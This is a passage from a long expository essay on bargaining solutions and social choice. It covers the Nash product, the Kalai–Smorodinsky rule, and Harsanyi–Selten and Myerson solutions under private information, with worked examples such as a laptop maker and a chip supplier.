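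Later formal work on "geometric utilitarianism", the view that a group should maximise such a weighted product, puts more emphasis on how the two rules respond to small changes. In the machine example, A's share of the hour equals A's exponent, so raising the exponent from 0.50 to 0.51 gives A another 36 seconds. Under the sum, raising A's weight from 1.99 to 2.01 while B's stays at 1 moves the entire hour from B to A. On this view, A and B could reach a compromise by haggling over exponents, but no weights for the sum would produce one.

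This complaint depends on each minute being worth as much as the last. When agents have diminishing returns, as they do for income in Lerner's argument, maximizing the sum also produces compromises, and these shift gradually as the weights change.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Suppose a contract now forbids B from using the machine for more than half an hour. Under Nash's fourth axiom the split stays the same, since B was going to get only half an hour anyway. But B now gets the most it could get, while A gets half of the most it could get. Some people think A has a claim to more.

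The game theorist Howard Raiffa had proposed a rule in 1953 that respects this claim. Let mᵢ be the most that player i could get while the other player does no worse than without an agreement. Raiffa's rule picks the efficient point at which the players' gains are in proportion to their largest possible gains:

$$\frac{x_1-d_1}{x_2-d_2}=\frac{m_1-d_1}{m_2-d_2}$$

Without the contract, A could gain at most 1 and B at most 2, and the rule gives each half an hour, as the product does. With the contract, both could gain at most 1. The rule then gives them equal utilities, so A gets 40 minutes and B gets 20.

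Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave axioms for this rule, which now usually carries their names. They kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth with monotonicity. Under this axiom, a player should not end up with less if the most they can get goes up for every utility level the other player might demand.

The product violates this condition. Suppose A and B can choose among three plans, or any lottery over them. The plans give A and B utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and both get 0 if they disagree. Then someone thinks of a fourth plan, which gives them (1, 0.7).

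| Available plans | Product rule: A, B | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| All four | 1, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.77 |

For any utility A might demand, B can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the product rule cuts B's utility from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both players' utilities to about 0.77, using a lottery between the second and fourth plans.

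But B's complaint isn't decisive. The new plan improves A's prospects far more than B's, and holding both players at 0.77 would leave A 0.23 worse off to spare B a loss of 0.07. How much the complaint matters depends on what the rule is for. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) finds the criticism of Nash's axiom convincing if the solution should reflect the players' bargaining power, but not if the group already has a welfare function. An arbitrator who ranks outcomes by a fixed standard has no reason to change the choice when a worse-ranked option disappears, but negotiators do if the best deal they could have hoped for is part of their bargaining position.

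A more technical reply is Roth's proof that with three or more players no rule is efficient, symmetric and monotonic, even if monotonicity applies only when each player's largest possible gain stays the same. Suppose that three players can fund one of two projects. The first project is worth 1 each to players 2 and 3 and nothing to player 1, and the second is worth 1 each to players 1 and 3 and nothing to player 2. Every efficient choice gives player 3 a utility of 1. If the feasible set then grows so that the players can divide 2 units of utility however they like, with nobody getting more than 1, the problem becomes symmetric, and an efficient and symmetric rule must give each player ⅔. Player 3 loses ⅓ even though the set of options has only grown.

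The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does very badly in the first of these problems. Each player could gain at most 1, so the rule requires equal gains, and the only feasible point with equal gains is the disagreement point, where nobody gains anything. The product rule selects a coin toss between the projects, which gives the players expected gains of ½, ½ and 1.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, repaired the rule by limiting the cases where monotonicity applies. Imai's version first makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's example it gives the same answer as the product.

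The two approaches are also closer than their history suggests. In *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, Rachmilevitch (2010) derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from axioms that include a restricted form of Nash's fourth axiom. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which bargaining norm a society could most easily sustain when people can break it at a cost. The answer can be Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about those costs.

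The Nash product and the proportional-gains rule are both scale-invariant, so refusing to compare people's utilities isn't enough to justify multiplying them. The case for multiplying also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, or another condition that rules out proportional gains.

### From bargains to a social ranking

A bargaining solution picks one outcome. Social choice theorists usually want a ranking of all of them, and they think of the group as a society whose members may never have negotiated. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, carried the product over to this setting. They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", an alternative that is one of the worst for everybody, and formulated criteria that a reasonable ranking should satisfy. With o as the origin, their function ranks an outcome x by

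$$W(x)=\sum_i \log\big(u_i(x)-u_i(o)\big)$$

which gives the same order as the product of everyone's gains over o.

Measuring utilities from the bottom is useful in practice because people are often unsure how good the best outcome could be. If someone discovers a new outcome that is better for B than any existing option, the ranking of the existing options stays the same. A rule that rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them can reverse that ranking, because raising the top of B's scale shrinks B's utilities for the old options.

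Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that a tiny change for someone very badly off, perhaps one they would hardly notice, can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose one person's utility is 0.001 above the origin and another's is 100 above it. Raising the first to 0.002 doubles the product, which more than offsets dropping the second from 100 to 51.

A defender of the product can answer that 0.001 and 100 are in different people's units and that nobody can say which is larger. Ng's phrase about a barely perceptible change partly answers this, because whether a person notices a difference is a fact about that person. Argenziano and Gilboa use the same kind of fact to set weights for the sum. If such facts are a legitimate basis for comparing people, the product leaves out relevant evidence. Ng sided with Bentham, partly because Harsanyi had shown that rational choice under risk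 leads to a linear function.

### Not knowing who one is

In the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the veil of ignorance to argue for the product. Behind the veil, maximising the average of everyone's expected utility requires a probability of being each person and a common scale for their utilities. Maximising the expected utility of whoever does worst requires no probabilities, but it does require a zero point for each person as well as a common scale.

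The averaging rule and the worst-case rule both give absurd results if the scale is badly chosen. Garrabrant illustrates this with two characters from *Sesame Street*. Cookie Monster gets an enormous amount of utility from each cookie, so the averaging rule gives him nearly all the resources. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility can rise only from zero to a tiny fraction of a unit, so the worst-case rule spends nearly everything on him.

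Garrabrant thinks we know something about the probabilities and the zero points but nothing about the scale. He treats the probability of being someone as like an empirical question, and the zero as a default world in which nobody's utility is negative. He shows that if both are given and some lottery puts everyone above zero, there is a scale on which the averaging rule and the worst-case rule recommend the same act. That act is the Nash solution, with the probabilities as exponents.

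To see why, let pᵢ be the probability of being person i, and find the act that maximises the weighted product of everyone's expected utilities. Changing the scales doesn't affect this choice, so we can rescale until the act gives everyone exactly 1. Suppose another act had a higher average, 1 + ε. Switching to it with a small probability would raise the average utility at the rate ε. The average logarithm would rise at the same rate, because everyone starts at 1, where the slope of the logarithm is 1. The product would then rise too, which contradicts the choice of the first act, so no act has a higher average.

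So the average can't exceed 1. The smallest utility can't exceed the average, so it can't exceed 1 either. The act is therefore best by both rules. In the machine example, doubling A's utilities gives 2x for A and 2(1 − x) for B. The average is then 1 for every division, and the even split is best by the worst-case rule.

Garrabrant at first claimed that only the Nash solution has this property, or nearly so, but corrected himself when readers questioned it. The claim is false if "worst-case" means only that the smallest utility is as large as possible. Suppose A and B divide an hour that is worth the same to both, while C has a separate benefit worth up to 1, which takes nothing from the others. Rescaling C's utility so that this benefit is worth only 0.01 makes C the worst off under almost every division, so the worst-case rule accepts any split that leaves A and B at least 0.01 each. The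 averaging rule accepts every split. The two rules therefore agree on a range of outcomes, but only the even split is the Nash solution.

The claim holds if everyone must also end up with equal utility. Choose the units so that this utility is 1, and suppose that 1 is also the highest possible average. The logarithm is concave, so for any act

$$\sum_i p_i\log u_i\ \le\ \log\sum_i p_iu_i\ \le\ \log 1=0$$

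The act that gives everyone 1 reaches 0. It therefore maximises the weighted product, and only one list of utilities can do that.

This is an elegant reason to multiply for someone who has no view about the scale and finds both rules appealing, but it isn't evidence about what the scale is. In the earlier example, adding the fourth plan changed the weights that make the two rules agree from equal to 1 for A and about 1.43 for B, even though nothing about B had changed. Someone who believes, as Harsanyi did, that there is a fact about how much B gains relative to A has no reason to expect these weights to match it. Garrabrant's further suggestion, that one might choose the Nash solution for fairness even if one could compare utilities, needs a separate defence.

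The series as a whole is about more than bargaining. Garrabrant uses "geometric rationality" for a group of techniques that maximise a geometric mean, including Kelly betting, in which a gambler chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, in which VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, gives a more exact definition, though Garrabrant doesn't think it good enough to use beyond that essay. A ranking of lotteries is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution P over non-negative utility functions such that the ranking puts a lottery L higher the larger its score:

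$$G(L)=\prod_U\Big(\sum_o L(o)\,U(o)\Big)^{P(U)}$$

Here L(o) is the probability of outcome o. Like the Nash product, the formula takes an arithmetic mean over outcomes and a geometric mean over utility functions. If P contains only one function, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If P contains several agents' functions, it is the weighted Nash product, which violates the independence axiom. Garrabrant rejects that axiom. The functions could also be the possible types of a single agent, and the product would then run over types.

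### The choice of zero

Multiplying removes the need for a common unit, but the result depends on where each utility's zero is set. *No independence of irrelevant alternatives*, an essay on Nash's solution, calls the disagreement point ugly and asks whether the fourth axiom can be kept without it. The machine example shows that it can't. Suppose that A can get anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes, that B gets the rest, and that no division serves as the disagreement point. After a change of units, the problem is the same for both agents, so a symmetric rule must give A 30 minutes. Now suppose that A must get at least 15 minutes. If we can choose each utility's zero as well as its unit, the problem is again the same for both agents, so the rule must give A 37.5 minutes. But the fourth axiom requires the rule to give A 30 minutes, because that division is still available.

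With a disagreement point, the conflict disappears, but the outcome then depends on where that point is. If A could use the machine for 24 minutes without any agreement and B couldn't use it at all, the product rule gives A those 24 minutes and splits the other 36 equally, so A ends up with 42. A can also gain by making threats. If A can credibly threaten to harm B as much as losing half an hour would, B's disagreement utility falls from 0 to −1 and A's share rises from 30 minutes to 45, without A ever having to carry out the threat. Neither change affects the choice of someone who maximises a weighted sum.

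The product also gives full influence to an agent who has almost nothing to gain. Suppose that one plan gives A and B 10 each and C nothing, while another gives A and B 1 each and C some small amount ε. Everyone gets 0 without an agreement. If the group chooses the first plan with probability q, the product is

$$(1+9q)^2\,(1-q)\,\varepsilon$$

This is largest at q = 17/27, or about 0.63, however small ε is. A and B each give up a third of their possible gain so that C can have a 37 per cent chance of ε. If ε were exactly 0, every lottery would score 0 because C could gain nothing. The group would have to leave C out of the product to get any answer, and would then choose the first plan for certain. An arbitrarily small change in what C can gain can therefore move q from 0.63 to 1.

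Denying that anyone can compare C's gain with A's doesn't fully answer this objection, because C's own choices can show that ε is trivial. For instance, C might not run a one-in-a-million risk of a broken finger to get it. A better defence is that C can block the agreement, and someone with little to gain also has little to lose by holding out. This is a good reason to expect C to do well in a real negotiation where everybody must consent, but a weaker reason for an arbitrator to favour C, since the arbitrator could choose the first plan.

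Money removes some of these difficulties. Nash pointed out that if the players can pay each other, and each one's utility is proportional to money over the relevant range, they should choose the trade with the largest total gain and then use payments to make their profits equal. Maximising the product therefore selects the same trade as maximising the sum. The two rules still treat the payments differently, and the payments that maximise the product depend on where each player's zero of utility is set.

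Suppose that a factory earns Alice 10 but its smoke costs Bob 6. If Alice may run the factory without Bob's consent, no further bargain can benefit both of them, so Alice keeps 10 and Bob is left at −6. If she needs his consent, the disagreement point is a closed factory, and opening it creates a surplus of 4 to share. Under the product rule, Alice opens the factory and pays Bob 8, so that each gains 2. Maximizing an equal-weight sum also opens the factory, but the sum is the same whatever Alice pays Bob.

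## Bargaining when each agent's utility function is private

Alice could settle on paying Bob 8 because both knew that her smoke costs him 6. If only Bob knows the cost, he can claim that it is 9. Under the product rule, Alice then pays 9.5, and Bob gains 3.5 instead of 2. Alice would expect claims like this and discount whatever Bob says, which hurts him if his cost really is 9.

So a bargaining rule has to specify what each type of Bob receives, given that Bob knows his type and Alice has only probabilities for it. Game theorists have extended Nash's product to this situation in two main ways, which differ in how they trade off one type of Bob against another.

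### A factor for each type

In the extension by Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, every possible type has its own factor in the product. An agreement can make the outcome depend on both players' types. Each type t works out its expected utility xₜ from the agreement, using its beliefs about the other player. Let dₜ be what t gets without an agreement, and let p(t) be the probability of t before anyone learns their type. The solution maximises

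$$\prod_{t\in T_1\cup T_2}(x_t-d_t)^{p(t)}$$

where T₁ and T₂ are the two players' sets of possible types. If Alice has one type and Bob has two equally likely ones, Alice's gain enters in full and the gain of each possible Bob enters as a square root. A player's exponents always add up to 1, so nobody becomes more powerful by having many possible types.

Most of the axioms behind the formula are versions of Nash's, but two new ones deal with types. Suppose Bob's cost may be 6 or 9, and we split the type with a cost of 6 into a left-handed Bob and a right-handed Bob. Handedness affects nobody's options or utilities, so the splitting axiom requires the agreement to stay the same. Equal exponents for all types would violate this axiom, because the Bob with a cost of 6 would count twice after the split.

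This axiom is what makes the exponents proportional to the probabilities. Suppose a type with probability p has the exponent a(p), and we split it into parts with probabilities νp and (1 − ν)p. Both parts get the same gain g, so together they contribute g to the power a(νp) + a((1 − ν)p). The solution stays the same in every problem only if

$$a(p)=a(\nu p)+a((1-\nu)p)$$

For positive exponents and all splits, this means a(p) is a constant times p. The players are symmetric, so the constant is the same for both, and we can set it to 1.

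Splitting alone would still allow exponents that also depend on how strongly Alice's type is correlated with Bob's. The mixing axiom excludes them. If two problems have the same types, feasible expected utilities and solution, but different probabilities for the combinations of types, then any problem whose probabilities are a weighted average of theirs must have that solution too. The product satisfies this axiom because its logarithm is a sum of terms p(t) log(xₜ − dₜ), which is linear in the probabilities. An agreement that maximises the sum under both sets of probabilities therefore also maximises it under any weighted average of them.

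The mixing axiom holds the feasible expected utilities fixed while the probabilities change. This is slightly odd, because a type's expected utility from an agreement usually depends on those probabilities. Weidner (1992), in *The generalized Nash bargaining solution and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, tried to derive the solution for mechanisms, which are rules that choose an outcome based on the players' reports about their types. A set of axioms singles out the solution if the players' types are independent, but Harsanyi and Selten's own axioms cannot be used if the types are not independent.

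### A laptop maker and a chip supplier

*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) uses an example to show the problem with waiting until types are revealed and then applying Nash's original rule. A laptop maker and a chip supplier negotiate over the profits from a new laptop. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the laptop maker knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have either. Both can check the hardware when production starts, so the contract can depend on it. The laptop maker is risk-neutral, while the supplier's utility is the square root of the money it receives. Without a contract, both get nothing.

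The table gives the profit in each case and what the supplier would receive under three contracts, all in millions of dollars. The last column is Myerson's solution, often called the neutral solution.

| Components | Chip | Profit | Nash's rule in each case | Product over types | Neutral solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | Old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
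| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

When types are known and the profit is m, Nash's rule maximises (m − v²)v, where v is the supplier's utility, so the supplier gets a third of the profit. Under this rule, a supplier with an old chip faces a gamble between $4M and $3M, which it values the same as a certain $3.48M. The laptop maker doesn't mind risk, so it could offer a flat $3.5M instead. Similarly, a supplier with a new chip would prefer a flat $4.5M to its gamble between $4M and $5M. Whichever components the laptop maker has, it expects to keep $8M under both arrangements. So at the interim stage, both types of supplier prefer the neutral contract to Nash's rule, and both types of laptop maker are indifferent.

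de Clippel and colleagues prove that this inefficiency is typical of problems with smooth feasible sets. Nash's rule balances the players' gains separately in each case, so they can't accept a worse deal in one case for a better deal in another.

Maximizing the product over types also removes the supplier's risk, but it pays the supplier $4M for either chip. Both types of supplier have the same utility function and the same exponent, so moving money from the type that gets more to the type that gets less raises the product. A new chip adds an average of $3M to the profit, but a supplier that has one gets none of this. That supplier would even prefer the inefficient contract, which is worth as much to it as a guaranteed $4.49M. The neutral solution pays the supplier a third of the average profit for its chip, which is $4.5M for a new chip and $3.5M otherwise.

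The supplier's preferred contract depends on whether it knows which chip it will have. Before it knows, it would choose the flat $4M, because the neutral contract gives it the same average payment with some risk. Once it knows, it prefers the neutral contract if it has the new chip and the flat $4M if it has the old one.

### Keeping the players honest

If nobody could check the chips, a supplier with an old chip would claim to have a new one and collect another $1M under the neutral contract. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, defined the solution for cases like this too, where agreements must give every type a reason to tell the truth.

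*On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem* (Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues, 1995) discusses an example from an earlier paper by Myerson. Two players, here called Carol and Dan, can share the cost of a $100 project. The project is worth $90 to Dan and either $90 or $30 to Carol, and only Carol knows which. If her value were known, Nash's rule would divide the gain equally, so Carol would pay $50 if she values the project at $90 and $20 if she values it at $30. But if the rule relied on Carol's own report, she would report $30 even when her value was $90, and so pay $30 less.

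The truth-telling constraints require that no type expect to gain by reporting another type. We can limit the search to mechanisms that satisfy these constraints without excluding any achievable outcome. If agents would lie under some other mechanism, we can build the effect of their lies into the rules and get the same outcome from honest reports.

Myerson generalises Nash's solution with three axioms. One, probability invariance, extends Nash's freedom to rescale utilities. If we halve the probability of some case and double everyone's utilities in it, nobody's choices change, so the agreement shouldn't either. The product over types violates this axiom because its exponents are the probabilities. Another, the extension axiom, replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives and links the solutions of related problems.

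The random-dictatorship axiom replaces symmetry. It applies when each player has an obvious mechanism to impose if given all the bargaining power. If a coin toss between these two mechanisms is efficient at the interim stage, the toss is a solution.

Kim (2022), in *Neutral public good mechanisms*, applies this to projects like Carol and Dan's. Suppose Carol's two possible values are equally likely. If she could dictate, they would always build, with Dan paying his full $90 and Carol paying $10. If Dan could dictate, he would ask her for $90 and build only if she agreed, for an expected gain of $40. (Asking for $30 would always succeed but gain him only $20.) Tossing a coin to decide who dictates gives the neutral solution. If Carol reports the high value, they always build and each pays $50 on average. If she reports the low value, they build with probability ½, and when they do, Carol pays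 $10 and Dan pays $90.

If Carol's value is high, she gains $40 by telling the truth. Claiming the low value would give her a 50 per cent chance of gaining $80, which is no better on average. But removing her incentive to lie means that when her value is low, they don't build the project half the time, even though it is worth $120 to the two of them and costs $100. If they always built it on the same terms, Carol would claim the low value whether or not it was true.

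Myerson also characterises the solution by "virtual" utilities, which exaggerate how a type differs from the types that are tempted to impersonate it. In the example, a Carol with the high value is tempted to claim the low one, so the low type's virtual value for the project is $10, even further below $90 than her real value of $30. Adding Dan's $90 gives $100, exactly the cost. Building therefore produces no virtual gain, so building half the time is as good as building always, and Carol and Dan each get 0. Nobody is tempted to impersonate the high type, so her virtual value stays at $90. The virtual gain is then $80, and each gets $40. On the virtual scale, the solution is efficient and divides the gain equally whichever type Carol is.

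Maximising the product over types under the same truth-telling constraints gives a different answer. The results below are for even odds, with each player's payment limited to between zero and the full cost.

| Rule | Carol's value | Chance of building | Carol pays | Dan pays | Carol's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product over types | $90 | 1 | $54 | $46 | $36 |
| Product over types | $30 | 0.4 | $0 | $100 | $12 |
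| Neutral solution | $90 | 1 | $50 | $50 | $40 |
| Neutral solution | $30 | 0.5 | $10 | $90 | $10 |

Dan's expected gain is $20 under both rules. As with the chips, the product over types gives the type with less to offer some of the gain that would otherwise go to the type with more.

When everyone can verify the types, no agent can pretend to be another type, and only the rescaling of utilities remains. In the laptop example, we can choose the supplier's unit of utility separately for each chip, so that each extra $1M is worth one unit to the supplier, as it is to the laptop maker. A supplier with an old chip then gets a utility of 7 from a payment of $3.5M, and a supplier with a new chip gets a utility of 9 from a payment of $4.5M.

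| Components and chip | Laptop maker | Supplier | Total | Half of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 8.5 | 7 | 15.5 | 7.75 |
| Old, new | 7.5 | 9 | 16.5 | 8.25 |
| New, old | 5.5 | 7 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| New, new | 10.5 | 9 | 19.5 | 9.75 |

The contract doesn't split the total equally in any single case, but every type gets half on average. For example, a supplier with an old chip gets 7, which is the average of 7.75 and 6.25. The flat $4M doesn't give every type half on average. With the units chosen the same way, it gives that supplier a utility of 8, while equal division would give an average of 7.25.

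### What negotiators would agree on

Because the axioms about what a reasonable agreement looks like can be doubted, de Clippel and colleagues model the negotiation itself. Each side proposes a contract. After seeing both proposals, each side privately decides whether to accept the other's terms or insist on its own. If both accept, a coin toss picks one of the contracts. If only one insists, its contract goes through with probability δ, and otherwise the deal collapses. If both insist, the deal always collapses. De Clippel and colleagues study what happens to equilibria in which both sides accept as δ approaches 1, so that insisting alone carries almost no risk.

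With known types, the agreement approaches Nash's solution. With private but verifiable types, some equilibria always approach an interim-efficient contract. If the feasible sets are smooth and meet one further mild condition, every such contract is a neutral solution. The laptop example meets these conditions, which rules out the flat $4M. Equilibria can also approach the inefficient contract that applies Nash's rule in each case, unless we assume that a player's unexpected offer can't reveal anything that player doesn't know.

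Results on bargaining with private information are usually much less definite, because a player can respond to any unusual offer by assuming the worst about whoever made it. Contracts whose terms depend on the players' types limit this problem. For example, a supplier with a new chip can make an offer that the laptop maker would accept whatever the chip turns out to be, so the laptop maker's suspicions don't matter.

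This is good evidence for the neutral solution as a prediction, at least where the types eventually become known. It is weaker evidence that the solution is fair, since the same model would presumably reward any advantage a type has. Less is certain where types stay private. In Pęski (2024), players bargain over a single good with payments, and in each round a randomly chosen player can propose any mechanism. If each player has two possible types, all equilibria give the same expected payoffs ex ante. Pęski still thinks bargaining under incomplete information has no fully satisfactory solution.

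### False reports

An arbitrator who didn't want to work out truth-telling constraints might ask people for their utility functions and apply a rule to the answers. People would then have an incentive to lie, in different ways depending on whether the rule adds or multiplies utilities.

If the arbitrator adds utilities, an agent can gain by exaggerating its scale. In the machine example, B gets the whole hour by reporting a larger utility per minute than A does, and A can respond with a still larger number. The arbitrator could require everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but agents could still gain by misreporting the values in between. Suppose A and B each have a favourite plan, worth 1 to that agent and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B. The compromise has the largest total, 1.1. If B claims that it is worth only 0.1, its total drops to 0.9 and the two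 favourites tie at 1. A coin toss between them gives B an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

Players gain nothing by exaggerating the scale of their utilities when these are multiplied, but they can gain by misstating their attitude to risk. When the laptop maker and the supplier divide a guaranteed $12M, the supplier gets $4M because its utility is the square root of the money it receives. It would get $6M if it could pass as risk-neutral. Kıbrıs's *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (2002) credits the general result to Kannai and to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). If everyone knows how the players rank riskless outcomes, each does best by declaring the least concave utility function that fits its own ranking, whatever the other declares. With a single good to divide, both claim to be risk-neutral, and the arbitrator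 applying Nash's rule splits it equally whatever their real attitudes to risk.

Risk aversion sometimes helps a player in bargaining. In the earlier example of the indivisible dollar, the risk-averse player got the better deal because disagreement meant a safe 25 cents and agreement meant a gamble. A risk-neutral player in that example would gain by pretending to be risk-averse.

With several goods, players can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is best against everything the other might declare. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that such a game can still have a good outcome. If both players received the same income and bought the goods at market-clearing prices, their true utilities would determine which allocations could result. Any of these allocations is also an equilibrium outcome when the players lie to the arbitrator.

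For example, Ann and Ben have an apple and an orange to divide. Ann values the apple at 2 and the orange at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. At equal prices, Ann buys the apple and Ben buys the orange. In the arbitration, both can claim to value the two fruits equally. The arbitrator then gives each of them half of the declared total, and can break the tie by giving Ann the apple and Ben the orange. Neither could get a better result by making a different false claim.

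Sobel's result holds for a class of rules that includes both the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so the choice between them may matter less once players report strategically. But as Kıbrıs points out, other equilibria can be inefficient. The good outcomes come from equilibria in which the players declare linear utilities, and an arbitrator could try to steer players toward these equilibria by accepting only linear declarations.

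### Is each possible Bob a separate party?

The product over types treats possible people much as Nash treated actual ones. This has strange results when nobody is bargaining. Suppose that Bob wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4, and that a host has to pour one of them without asking. Getting the right drink is worth 1 to Bob either way, and the wrong one is worth 0. If the host serves tea with probability q, the product over the two hypotheses is

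$$q^{0.6}(1-q)^{0.4}$$

This is largest at q = 0.6, where Bob gets the drink he wants with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The expected sum is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1, so the host serves tea and Bob gets the drink he wants with probability 0.6.

The sum seems clearly right here. Before knowing what he will feel like drinking, Bob would choose tea for certain over the lottery. The Bob who wants coffee would prefer the lottery, but it comes up only because Bob can't tell the host which drink he wants. If he could, the host could serve whatever he asked for, which would give both possible Bobs a utility of 1. Maximizing the product over types would also lead to this policy.

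The case for treating each possible Bob separately is stronger in a negotiation, because Bob already knows which one he is and the agreement needs his consent. If the agreement leaves one type no better off than no agreement would, a Bob of that type has no reason to sign. Maximizing the product over types avoids such agreements whenever possible, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

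Kim gives a further reason, which goes back to Myerson. A bargainer who pushed for exactly what suits his own type would reveal that type, and the other side could use the information against him. He does better to hide his type by asking for a compromise between what he wants and what he might have wanted as another type. The other possible Bobs then influence the agreement even though they don't exist. This argument supports some compromise between types, but not the product in particular, and Kim uses it in favour of the neutral solution.

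Neither reason applies to a planner who is merely ignorant. The coffee-loving Bob can't walk away from the host's table, and no negotiation takes place in which he could reveal too much. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 describe what the host knows about one person, and that person's expected utility is the natural thing to maximise on his behalf. (Like any expected sum, this requires a common unit for the two hypotheses.)

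One can accept this and still multiply across people. A planner could average each person's utility over the hypotheses and then multiply the averages:

$$\prod_i\Big(\sum_t p_i(t)\,(x_{i,t}-d_{i,t})\Big)^{\alpha_i}$$

Here xᵢ,ₜ is the expected utility of person i if their type is t. If Bob is the only person, he gets tea under this rule. So uncertainty about what Bob wants isn't in itself a reason to take a geometric mean over his possible tastes, even for someone who takes the geometric mean of Bob's and Alice's utilities.

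Zeng and colleagues also separate arbitrators from bargainers, but come to another rule. An arbitrator loses reputation if somebody turns out to be worse off than without an agreement. They therefore require that nobody loses under any combination of types, which rules out making Dan pay $100 for a project worth $90 to him. Subject to that and to truth-telling, their arbitrator maximises

$$\sum_t P(t)\sum_i \log U_i(t)$$

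where P(t) is the arbitrator's probability for the combination of types t, and Uᵢ(t) is player i's gain in that case. One advantage is that the players and the arbitrator don't need to share the same probabilities. But in the laptop example this rule simply applies Nash's rule in each case, and both types of supplier would prefer a contract that costs the laptop maker nothing. It also gives Bob the 60/40 lottery if the host can't ask. Averaging logarithms over cases makes the arbitrator averse to a kind of risk that the people concerned may not mind.

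Planning and negotiation are not always clearly distinct. Kim considers players who choose a mechanism when each may, with some small probability, already know their own type. However small that probability is, the set of efficient mechanisms is the same as if every player knew their type. Kim concludes that assuming a veil of ignorance is unsafe unless the veil is perfect. But every mechanism that was efficient behind the veil is still in the larger set, so a planner who chose one of them still chose efficiently by the interim standard, though other choices are now defensible too.

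### When all the types exist

Now suppose the host has one pot and a hundred guests, sixty of whom want tea and forty of whom want coffee. Serving tea would leave forty actual people, not hypothetical ones, with nothing they like, so someone who finds the Nash product fair between people has the usual reasons to prefer the lottery.

Treutlein's model of cooperation between distant agents is closer to this case than to the single Bob. Its many players can't communicate, but each expects sufficiently similar players to reason as it does, so it can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. A type is a set of values together with a situation, and players of the same type act alike. Treutlein proposes that they choose the agreement that maximises the product over types, again with prior probabilities as exponents. With many players, a type with a higher prior probability should have more members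 on average, so the exponents roughly measure the size of each population. Harsanyi and Selten's axioms cover only two players, so with more players the formula is a plausible extension rather than a theorem.

If each player's contribution to others simply adds up, the expected utility of a player of type t is

$$EU_t=u_{t,t}+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}$$

Here n is the number of players, uₜ′,ₜ is what a player of type t′ contributes to the goals of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′. When n is large, the first term hardly matters, and a player's possible gains from trade depend on how common they believe the other types are.

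Uncertainty about types doesn't by itself prevent trade. In one of Treutlein's examples, everyone agrees that each player has a 75 per cent chance of being the first type and a 25 per cent chance of being the second. If every player pursues only its own goals, the types get expected utilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Maximizing the product over types raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39.

Trade suffers when each type expects most other players to be like itself. Treutlein models two equally likely types, each of which believes that another player is of its own type with probability p. Each player divides its resources between the two types' goals. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, the proportional gain from trade is

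$$\frac{\sqrt{1-2p(1-p)}}{p}-1$$

When the belief in the other type, 1 − p, is small, the gains are roughly proportional to its square. Players of the other type seem rare, so their help counts for less and the agreement has each player spend less on the other type's goals. With logarithmic utilities, the gains fall more slowly, especially when resources are plentiful. The table shows the results of Treutlein's formulas for three levels of belief.

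| Belief that another player is of the other type | Square-root utility | Logarithmic, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

Under logarithmic utility, the first small share of a large stock of resources produces most of the utility of the whole stock. A player can therefore do a lot for the other type's goals while giving up little of its own, so trade remains worthwhile even with a type it thinks is rare. All these figures depend on the assumption that the players' beliefs come from a common prior. Treutlein warns that without one the gains could shrink further, or the analysis could break down altogether.

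## When only rankings or noisy estimates of utilities are known

The product over types requires a probability for every utility function an agent might have. Someone who runs an election, or trains an AI system on people's feedback, usually has less information, such as a ranking from each person or some choices between pairs of options. Social choice theory, which studies voting and other methods of group decision, mostly works with such information.

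Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) argue in *Policy Aggregation* that a rule for combining objectives should depend only on what we can learn from the agents' behaviour. Behaviour doesn't reveal the zero or the unit of a utility function, so changing either one shouldn't change the group's choice. With the equal-weight sum, it can. The Nash product doesn't depend on the units, but someone still has to set the zero. A rule that uses only rankings depends on neither. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that rankings are also easier to collect, because people don't have to work out their exact utilities or reveal them.

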